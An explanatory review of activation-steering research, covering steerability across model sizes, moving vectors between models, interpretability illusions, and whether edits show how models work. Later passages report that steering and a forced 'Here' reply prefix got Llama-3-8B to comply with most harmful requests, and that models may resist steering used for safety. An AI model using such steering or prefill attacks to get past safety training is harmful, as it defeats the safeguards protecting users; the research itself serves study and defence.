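Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, the last of whom also worked on the *Science* study, went back to the 512 concepts in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026). In Llama's chat format, four tokens introduce the model's reply: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a newline. The researchers made vectors from the hidden state at each of these in Llama-3.1-8B and counted how many concepts they could steer:

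| Token | Fears | Topophiles | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Newline | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

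The *Science* study used the closing marker, which worked for about half of the concepts. No single token was best for every class of concept. Moving two tokens back raised the success rate for fears from 10.3% to 74.5% but lowered it for moods from 99.0% to 72.5%.

For the last row, Davarmanesh and colleagues make three changes. At each layer, they choose the token with the highest attention to the added instruction, on the theory that it has absorbed the most information about the concept. They label each prompt that contains an instruction with the amount of attention instead of a 1, since the instruction may affect some prompts more than others. And they steer only the layers where attention to the instruction is significantly higher than chance would explain. Together, these changes bring the success rate to about 95%.

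Changing how the vector is made can raise an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 49% to 95%, so a difference between two models may mean only that the original method suited one of them better. This weakens the evidence that larger models are inherently easier to steer. A larger model also has little room to improve on 95% in this test. The improved method nearly doubled the number of steered concepts across several architectures and in models with up to 70 billion parameters, so its advantage isn't limited to small models.

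Larger models also follow written instructions better. In the AxBench tests at layer 20, steering with a difference of means scored higher in the larger Gemma model, but prompting improved more, so the gap between the two methods widened. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the method can activate concepts "in ways that prompting cannot give you answers to". That may be true of some concepts, but testing it requires a comparison with good prompts at each model size.

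*Mind the Coherence Gap*, a small study on the Alignment Forum, compared prompting with an automatic steering tool from Goodfire in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It used ten goals and 30 prompts for each goal. Prompting was about the best method overall. Steering alone produced less of the intended behaviour and lowered the coherence score by about 0.6 points.

### Uneven results across 36 models

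*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies of these methods had used only a handful of models. In the larger sample, the effects varied greatly, with many models showing no improvement and some doing worse.

This seems to contradict the *Science* study, but the methods are different. Da Silva and colleagues tested three:

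- DoLa compares the probabilities the model would give each token at an early layer with those at the last layer, and favours tokens whose probability has risen. It is meant to make answers more factual.
- Function vectors come from prompts with worked examples of a task, such as "hot → cold, big → small". The experimenter averages the outputs of selected attention heads and adds the result to the hidden state for a prompt without examples.
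- Task vectors also come from prompts with examples, but here the experimenter copies the whole hidden state into the run without examples.

None of these methods learns a direction for a fear or a mood. DoLa compares each answer's probability at an early layer and the last layer, without inserting a pattern, and assumes that the correct answer's probability grows by the larger factor. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. If "Canberra" rises from 10% at the early layer to 30% at the last, while "Sydney" stays at 40%, DoLa ranks "Canberra" higher because its probability has tripled. In another model, "Canberra" might already be at 30% at the early layer and stay there, while "Sydney" rises from 20% to 40%. DoLa would then select "Sydney". Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind all three methods are fundamentally flawed.

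The measures of success also differ. A function vector for antonyms succeeds only if the model gives a correct antonym, of which there may be just one or two, whereas a vector for fear of marriage succeeds if the reply expresses that fear in any of many ways. The two sets of results could therefore both be right. Newer Llama models may be easy to steer towards a persona, while methods that depend on finer details of the network fail in many model families. Running the 512-concept test on the same 36 models would show how far the *Science* result extends.

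A model's size may matter less than its other properties. *SteeringControl* (2025) compared five steering methods in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are almost the same size. Success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, and poor combinations had severe side effects on other behaviours. But some behaviours seem to be easy or hard to steer across models. Tan and colleagues found that how well a behaviour could be steered depended mostly on the set of questions, and was similar in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B.

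### Resistance in a larger model

A large model can also recover from steering while it is still writing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026) studied this in Llama-3.3-70B. In one test, they steered the model towards the topic of body positions while it answered a maths question. They found sparse autoencoder features that appear to detect when the text has gone off topic and help trigger a correction.

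The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that if a model from December 2024 can already recover from steering, stronger models may become hard to steer, and developers shouldn't rely on steering for safety. This remains a guess about the trend until there are better experiments on larger models, which the post also calls for.

Resistance to steering in a 70-billion-parameter model is compatible with the finding that larger models are more steerable, because the vectors and the edits differed. A vector for body positions conflicts with a maths problem, which the model can return to, whereas a vector for a persona doesn't conflict with a question about life. McKenzie and colleagues had an autoencoder for only one layer, so the layers above it could respond to the change without being edited themselves. Beaglehole and colleagues changed nearly every layer, leaving few unedited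 layers to correct the change. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test steering towards harmful content, so it is unclear whether the same features would resist it.

### Using a vector unchanged after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights and usually changes them only a little, so a direction has a good chance of keeping its meaning. Models trained separately lack this connection and can use completely different directions for the same computation, according to Elhage and colleagues' rotation argument. For example, if the second model's hidden states were the first's rotated by 90°, the vector (1, 0) in the first would correspond to (0, 1) in the second, so adding (1, 0) to the second model's hidden states would insert something else.

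Hua and colleagues successfully moved a vector against test awareness between two versions of a model, making it before the model's extra training and using it afterwards. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues, which found that vectors can transfer between models in the same architectural family, especially for concepts such as power-seeking. A shared architecture isn't enough to explain such transfer, because two models with the same design may have started from different random weights, and then there is no particular reason to expect an unchanged vector to work.

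Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, trained autoencoders to map activations even between a base model and its fine-tuned version. They describe these maps as "lightweight safety switches" that let a developer switch between the two models' behaviours. This is evidence that the two models' activations correspond, but it doesn't test whether a vector from one model would work in the other without the map.

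The simplest test is to make one vector from the base model and another from the fine-tuned model, add each to the fine-tuned model, and compare the effects, with a random vector of the same length as a control. The result may depend on the concept, since training that changes how a model refuses requests is more likely to alter its refusal direction than its direction for cheese.

### Translating a vector with a linear map

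Moving a vector between separately trained models is harder. Their hidden states may not even have the same number of entries, so the vector has to be translated. The idea goes back to machine translation, where *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013) found that the word vectors for *one* to *five* in English and *uno* to *cinco* in Spanish had similar arrangements, and that a single matrix could convert vectors from one language to the other.

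For language models, the experimenter runs the same prompts through model A and model B and records a pair of hidden states for each, xᵢ from A and zᵢ from B. Least squares then finds the matrix M and offset b that minimise

Σ ‖Mxᵢ + b − zᵢ‖²

Suppose M turns (1, 0) into (0, 2) and (0, 1) into (1, 0). These two facts determine what M does to every other vector with two entries. Since (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), M turns it into (0, 2) + (1, 0) = (1, 2).

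We can map a steering vector from model A to model B without the offset b. Suppose b = (5, 5) and model A has the hidden state (3, 1). M turns this into (1, 6), and adding b gives (6, 11) in model B. If we first add the steering vector (1, 1) in model A, we get (4, 2), which becomes (7, 13) in model B. The difference between the two results is again (1, 2), whatever the value of b, because b is added to both.

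The map can change a vector's length, as it does here from 1.41 to 2.24. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) therefore rescales the translated vector to length 1 so that strengths are comparable across vectors in model B.

A probe needs a different rule because it turns a hidden state into a score. To use A's probe on B, we need a map from B back to A. If w is the probe's vector and R is the matrix of this map, the translated probe is Rᵀw. In the example, R turns (0, 2) back into (1, 0) and (1, 0) back into (0, 1), so the probe (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.5). Leaving out the offset, A's hidden state (3, 1) corresponds to (1, 6) in B. The original probe gives 3 + 1 = 4, and the translated one gives 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. Translating the probe like a steering vector would give (1, 2) and a score of 1 + 2 × 6 = 13.

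For real models, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fits the reverse map separately, because no exact inverse exists when the hidden states have different sizes. It also tests a stricter map, orthogonal Procrustes. When the sizes are equal, this map can only rotate or reflect the space, so the rules for moving probes and steering vectors between models give the same answer.

### When the map is wrong

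Hidden states have 2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, so a linear map between them has about 8.3 million numbers to learn. Fitting it without other constraints takes at least 2,305 pairs of hidden states. With fewer, the map could match every pair exactly and still be wrong for new prompts.

The shared prompts must also involve the concept. If the second entry of A's hidden state were 0 in all of them, they would contain no information about where (0, 1) should go. Some fitting methods would then send it to (0, 0), and the vector (1, 1) would become (0, 2), with half of the concept missing. Even a large collection of prompts could have this problem if none of them involved cheese.

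Even a well-fitted map can transfer a concept only if the two models represent it in compatible ways. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fits its map on prompts that exclude the texts about the concept, so a transferred vector can work only if this general map also happens to match the concept's directions in both models. The paper adds that a successful transfer shows the translated direction's effect in the target model but doesn't prove that the two representations are identical.

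### How well translated vectors work

*Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to move a steering matrix between models. The matrix, W, changes how closely the final hidden state matches each word's vector. If H maps the target model's word vectors to those of the source model, the matrix for the target model is HᵀWH. The paper applied a matrix learned in GPT-2 large to models with 124 million to 6 billion parameters.

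*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved ordinary steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. It fitted a map between the models on the output weights that each uses to score tokens, which requires no shared prompts. In most cases, as the steering strength changed, the translated vector had similar effects to the larger model's own vector, which is a strong baseline because it shows how much steering was possible. The map was fitted at the end of the network but worked on vectors that act in earlier layers, which suggests that the residual stream uses similar directions at different depths. The method works only if the two models' output weights have a similar arrangement, which is more likely within a model family.

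The average can hide complete failures. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved vectors that control the language of the reply from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B to layer 33 of Gemma 2 9B, both a little over three-quarters of the way up. The prompts contained no request for the target language, so any change in language had to come from the vector. The transferred vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few results in between. If half of the languages kept 90% of the effect and half kept 5%, the average would be 47.5%, far from the result for any single language.

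Oozeer and colleagues tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and report that interventions from smaller models can align larger ones efficiently. A developer could look for vectors in a small model and use them in a larger one, but the larger model still has to run on the shared prompts. Once those activations are available, it is usually simpler to compute a difference of means for a single concept directly. Translation saves work mainly when one map can carry many vectors, or when the small model has something that would take a lot of compute to reproduce, such as a sparse autoencoder or a large set of trained vectors.

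*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses stricter controls. Its vectors come from the Jacobian lens, which gives each word its own direction. The paper fits a Procrustes map on some words and tests it on others that don't share a stem with them, so a map fitted on "run" isn't tested on "running". It compares the translated vector with the target model's own vector, a random direction, and a vector translated by a map fitted on wrongly paired words. If vectors from the wrongly paired map steered just as well, the effect could not come from matching concepts.

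The paper concludes that language and vision models match approximately up to a rotation. This is a stronger claim than that some linear map works, because a rotation preserves the angles between concepts. The matrix in the example changes those angles, since the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45° apart in model A but their translations are 27° apart in model B. The result concerns directions selected for their effect on words, and the rest of the hidden state might not match as well.

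Translating a grafted pattern would take more steps than translating a vector, because Wu and colleagues set neurons to fixed values, so the size of the change depends on what those neurons contained before. Suppose we set A's first neuron to 4. If it was 3, the change is (1, 0), which becomes (0, 2) in B. If it was already 4, nothing should change. To copy this in B, an experimenter would have to use the reverse map to estimate what A's neuron would have contained, then send the difference back through M. A real map would usually spread that difference across nearly all of B's neurons, so a pattern confined to a small group of neurons in A would not stay that way in B.

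## Does a changed output show that the model itself uses the pattern?

If inserting a pattern for cheese makes a model write about cheese, the pattern is sufficient for that output, at least on the prompts tested. If removing the pattern leaves the model unable to write about cheese, the pattern is necessary. Neither result shows that the model ordinarily uses the pattern, meaning that text about cheese produces it and later layers use it to predict the next word.

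One of these three claims can be true while another is false. Suppose two neurons both rise from 0 to 3 in texts about cheese, and a later neuron takes the larger of the two values. The model uses this pair, and raising either neuron is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because zeroing only one changes nothing. A neuron that is always 5, and that later layers need to write any sensible text, is necessary for writing about cheese, even though its value has nothing to do with cheese. A vector can also raise the logit of "cheese" even if no text ever moves the hidden state along it.

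| Claim | Experiment | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern is sufficient | Insert it on prompts unrelated to the concept | The edit may act through a route the model doesn't normally use |
| The pattern is necessary | Remove it on prompts that normally elicit the concept | Self-repair can hide a real role, and general damage can look like one |
| The model ordinarily uses the pattern | Swap its natural values between inputs with and without the concept | The swap may affect more than the values it copies |

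The third experiment is a kind of patching. When an experimenter copies only one direction of a hidden state, the result can contain values that neither input produced, so this experiment may not be the safest, even though the copied values come from real inputs.

### The subspace illusion

Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first, x, is 1 in texts about cheese and 0 in others, but no later layer responds to it. Increasing the second, y, would raise the logit of "cheese", but y is 0 for every text. This layer therefore plays no part in the model's writing about cheese.

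Now we patch from the cheese text into the other one along the diagonal v = (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. The cheese text's state, (1, 0), has a component of 0.71 along v, and the other text's state, (0, 0), has a component of 0. The patch therefore adds 0.71v = (0.5, 0.5) to the other text's state.

| What we copy from the cheese text | New state | Effect on the "cheese" logit |
|---|---|---|
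| x | (1, 0) | None |
| y | (0, 0) | None |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | None |
| The diagonal | (0.5, 0.5) | Rises |

The difference between the two texts comes entirely from x, but the patch writes half of that difference into y. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They call x causally disconnected and y dormant. The patch activates a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary texts.

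They found a real case in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 is between these two groups of heads but contributes little.

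Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in a chosen way. They trained one direction in the neurons of this feed-forward block and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how much this reduced the correct name's logit lead over the wrong name. A 100% reduction would give the two names equal logits.

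| What they patched | Fall in the lead, feed-forward block | Fall in the lead, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire set of activations | −8% | 123.6% |

The block's output matrix turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. Removing the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions eliminated most of its effect, and patching every neuron in the block slightly helped the model give the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed both tests. (No part of the residual stream is unreadable by every later component, so for that column the researchers counted what three of the later heads can read.)

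Testing on new sentences doesn't rule out the illusion. The researchers measured the 46.7% on names, objects and sentence templates that weren't in the training set. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random matrices, so such a direction need not reflect anything the block learned. They expect to find one in most feed-forward blocks that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

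### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, accept that such directions will be common but regard them as facts about how networks represent information, not illusions.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that the test for readable parts also rejects good directions. They use a toy network from the original paper that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the signal, so patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. But only (0, 0.4, 0.2) of the direction (0, 0, 1) is readable, and they find that patching with that part alone raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change.

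This result depends on leaving the readable part at its reduced length of about 0.45. Patching along a direction normally requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the readable part to that length gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes the test. But the illusory direction in this network, which combines the first two units, then also passes, because the network has only one output and every direction with any effect has the same readable part. We therefore can't use the toy network to judge whether the test works. The test does work in the two-coordinate example, because the readable part of the diagonal is y, and patching y has no effect.

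Wu, Geiger and colleagues also object to the measure of success. The direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as finding no relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a single component matters if it halves the right name's lead over the wrong one. That lead averages about 3.5 logits, so the right name is 33 times as likely. A fall of 46.7% would reduce this to about 6 times, which is a real effect even though the answer rarely changes.

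The reply's criticism of a second experiment is stronger. To change the model's answers about facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, the original paper trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction could pass this test just by producing the one answer it was trained to produce.

Part of the disagreement can't be settled by experiment, because the same layer has two valid descriptions. In the two-coordinate example, let p = x + y and q = x − y, so y = (p − q)/2. In texts about cheese, p and q are both 1. We could therefore say that p and q both represent cheese and that their effects on the output cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this alternative but find it implausible that so many layers would contain signals that cancel almost exactly. Under either description, the layer as a whole doesn't make the model more likely to write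 "cheese" when the text is about cheese, so the diagonal patch is not evidence that the model ordinarily relies on this layer for the concept.

The same caution applies to trained steering vectors. In the example, training a vector to produce "cheese" would give a multiple of (0, 1). Adding this vector produces "cheese" even though no text ever changes y, while adding the difference of means, (1, 0), has no effect.

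### States that no prompt produces

A more general objection is that adding a vector puts the model in a state it would never reach by reading text. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove a version of this, that almost surely no prompt produces the steered hidden states. The function from prompts to hidden states is therefore not surjective, meaning that some hidden states come from no prompt.

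Adding a pattern to a hidden state almost always gives a state that no prompt produces, because there are far fewer prompts than possible hidden states. Suppose a hidden state is a single number and the only three prompts give 0.31, 1.74 and 2.90. Adding 0.50 gives 0.81, 2.24 and 3.40, none of which any prompt produces. The result can match another prompt's state only if the added number equals the difference between two of the original states, such as 1.74 − 0.31 = 1.43, and a number chosen in any other way almost never does.

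The proof needs several assumptions:

- The model's nonlinear functions are smooth in a strict sense (real-analytic), which is true of the widely used GELU but not of max(0, h).
- Training started from random weights and took a finite number of steps.
- The experimenter adds the vector at every token.
- The computer stores numbers with unlimited precision.

Under these assumptions, the result holds with probability 1 for a random vector and for a difference between the mean hidden states of two groups of at least two texts each. With only one text in each group, adding the vector to the second text's hidden state could reproduce the first's exactly. Even if someone designs a vector to match another prompt's hidden state at one token, the states almost surely differ at the next token.

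Mishra and colleagues also searched for prompts that would reproduce steered hidden states in three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that reproduces the hidden state, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary hidden states but failed at the first token for every steered prompt. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering.

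The theorem is only about exact matches. In the example with three prompts, adding 0.0001 also gives states that no prompt produces, yet it would hardly affect the output. The theorem doesn't distinguish between a tiny edit and one that turns the text into nonsense, so it can't be used to identify which steered states are abnormal enough to matter. The researchers leave the question of how close steered states are to prompted ones to future work. Their theory also doesn't cover the limited precision of real computers, though their experiments gave similar results on a model with 4-bit numbers.

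The theorem also doesn't rule out a prompt that produces the same *output* by other means. In the same paper, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 3.8% of harmful requests normally, 99.0% with steering, and 92.8% when the researchers forced its reply to begin with "Here". A version of the model with extra safety training never complied in the "Here" test but still complied 91% of the time with steering. Steering can therefore reveal a behaviour that this simple attack doesn't elicit, but its success alone doesn't show that users could elicit the behaviour with text. A steered model may also be doing something that it never does when reading. To show that the model itself uses the pattern, an experimenter needs separate evidence that ordinary inputs move the activations along the same direction, by a similar amount and with a similar effect.

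### Locating a fact and editing it

If a successful edit showed where a model stores information, edits should work best where other methods locate that information. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, can state correctly. Their edits change weights instead of activations, but the inference from a successful edit to a storage location is the same.

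To locate a fact, they used causal tracing. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject, such as "Space Needle", which lowered the probability of "Seattle" as its location. Then they restored the original feed-forward activations around one layer at a time and measured how much of that probability returned. Separately, they used a method called ROME to edit one layer at a time so that the model would give a false answer.

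The tracing results were almost unrelated to edit success. At layer 6, where people usually apply ROME to this model, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results explained only another 0.1%.

ROME achieved over 96% of the maximum possible effect at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But this further weakens the inference from editing to location, since an edit that succeeds at nearly every layer doesn't show where the fact is stored. Makelov and colleagues found that they could approximate ROME's edits in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL by changing a single direction in the feed-forward neurons, and that the effect vanished when they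 removed the unreadable part of that direction. This could explain why edits succeed at so many layers, since an edit can apparently create a new route to the answer in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with edits to activations. They used inference-time intervention, choosing which attention heads to edit with classifiers for truthfulness. In Alpaca-7B, shifting the activations of the 16 chosen heads by a difference of means made answers more truthful, while the same kind of shift in 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looked like good evidence that the chosen heads were special.

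They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning throughout the model. When heads were edited one at a time, 5 of 24 randomly selected heads worked, and none of the 5 had scored well with the classifiers. If that sample is typical, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work on their own. It would make little sense to say that the model stores truthfulness in each of them.

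Tracing can sometimes help show where to edit. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in missing tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. Tracing pointed to the early and middle feed-forward blocks at the last token of the subject, and edits worked best at that token in an overlapping range of layers. The ranges didn't match exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by trying them. This is compatible with the GPT-J result, because tracing can indicate a broad region that works on average without predicting the best layer for a particular fact.

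*Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found in three models that locating a piece of information only weakly predicted what an intervention would do. A trial intervention at low strength predicted this much better, so an experimenter who wants to control the output should run a small trial first. Understanding the model is harder, because an edit that works may be weak evidence of where the information is located.

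### Controls

Adding a random vector of equal length tests whether any disturbance of that size would have produced the effect. With 19 random vectors, the concept's vector would have the largest effect by chance only one time in 20. But this test is easy to pass, because in a model with 4,096 entries per hidden state, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 with any given direction, so it hardly affects whatever the later layers respond to.

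Vectors for unrelated concepts are a stricter control because the model responds to them. A "volcano" vector of the same length should produce text about volcanoes without mentioning cheese more than usual. If mentions of cheese also increase, perhaps because both vectors came from enthusiastic travel writing, the "cheese" vector represents more than cheese. If the experimenter trained the edit, the control needs training too. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, editing random heads seemed to have little effect until the edits were as good as those for the chosen heads.

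Testing removal as well as insertion can reveal a vector that is sufficient to change the output but that the model doesn't use. In the two-coordinate example, adding (0, 1) produces "cheese", but projecting it out of a cheese text changes nothing, because y is already 0. This test fails for the diagonal, though. Projecting the diagonal out of (1, 0) gives (0.5, −0.5), which lowers the "cheese" logit and makes the direction look necessary. Setting the whole layer to (0, 0), its value for other texts, leaves y unchanged, which shows that the direction isn't necessary. So an experimenter who edits one direction should also patch or remove the entire component that contains it.

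Fixing the prediction in advance prevents the experimenter from choosing a favourable result afterwards. Suppose someone tries 20 combinations of layer and strength, each with an independent 5% chance of appearing to work by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A precise prediction is also harder to satisfy by accident. For example, McCoy and colleagues edited one number in a calculation and could say beforehand what the new answer should be. If an edit changes two things at once, each needs its own test. Wu and colleagues did this in their recurrent-network experiment by changing only the input letter.

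In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked two models, Gemma-4-E4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whether the author of a personal story was in the wrong. Half of the prompts added "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." This suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% in DeepSeek. However, a search of 500 responses from each model found that only 4 of Gemma's and 113 of DeepSeek's explicitly mentioned the suggestion.

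To find out how the suggestion affected the reasoning, the researchers ran the same response text after both versions of the prompt. Any difference in the next-token probabilities therefore had to come from the prompt. They then trained a small network to edit the residual stream so that one version's predictions matched the other's. The most important edits fell mainly on the words of the question and on filler such as spaces, line breaks and punctuation.

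A trained edit could have changed the output through a mechanism the original model doesn't use, so Im and colleagues treated this result only as a hypothesis and tested it by patching the original models. They copied activations at the question and filler tokens from one run into the other, without the trained network. This recovered 16.2% of the difference in predictions in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Across the comparisons, patching these tokens recovered about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens.

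The researchers also checked whether the trained edits mattered simply because they were large. An edit's estimated importance correlated with its measured effect at 0.58 in Gemma and 0.68 in DeepSeek. The correlations for size alone were 0.36 and 0.53, so size accounts for a good part of the relationship, particularly in DeepSeek. A stricter random-token control would choose tokens whose activations differ just as much between the two prompts.

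This is fairly good evidence that some of the suggestion's influence normally passes through these tokens in the models, because the patched values come from the models' responses to real prompts. But more than 80% of the difference remained after the patch, and the study covers only one kind of suggestion and one set of stories.

Im and colleagues also have a result that bears on the question of closeness that Mishra and colleagues left open. When Im and colleagues trained their network to match the other run's activations instead of its predictions, the activations came closer to that run's, but the behaviour didn't. In DeepSeek, the share of the difference in predictions that the network recovered fell from 47.8% to 20.4%, and in Gemma the edits could make the predictions worse than no edit. Being close to a natural hidden state therefore doesn't guarantee natural behaviour, so an experimenter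 has to measure both.
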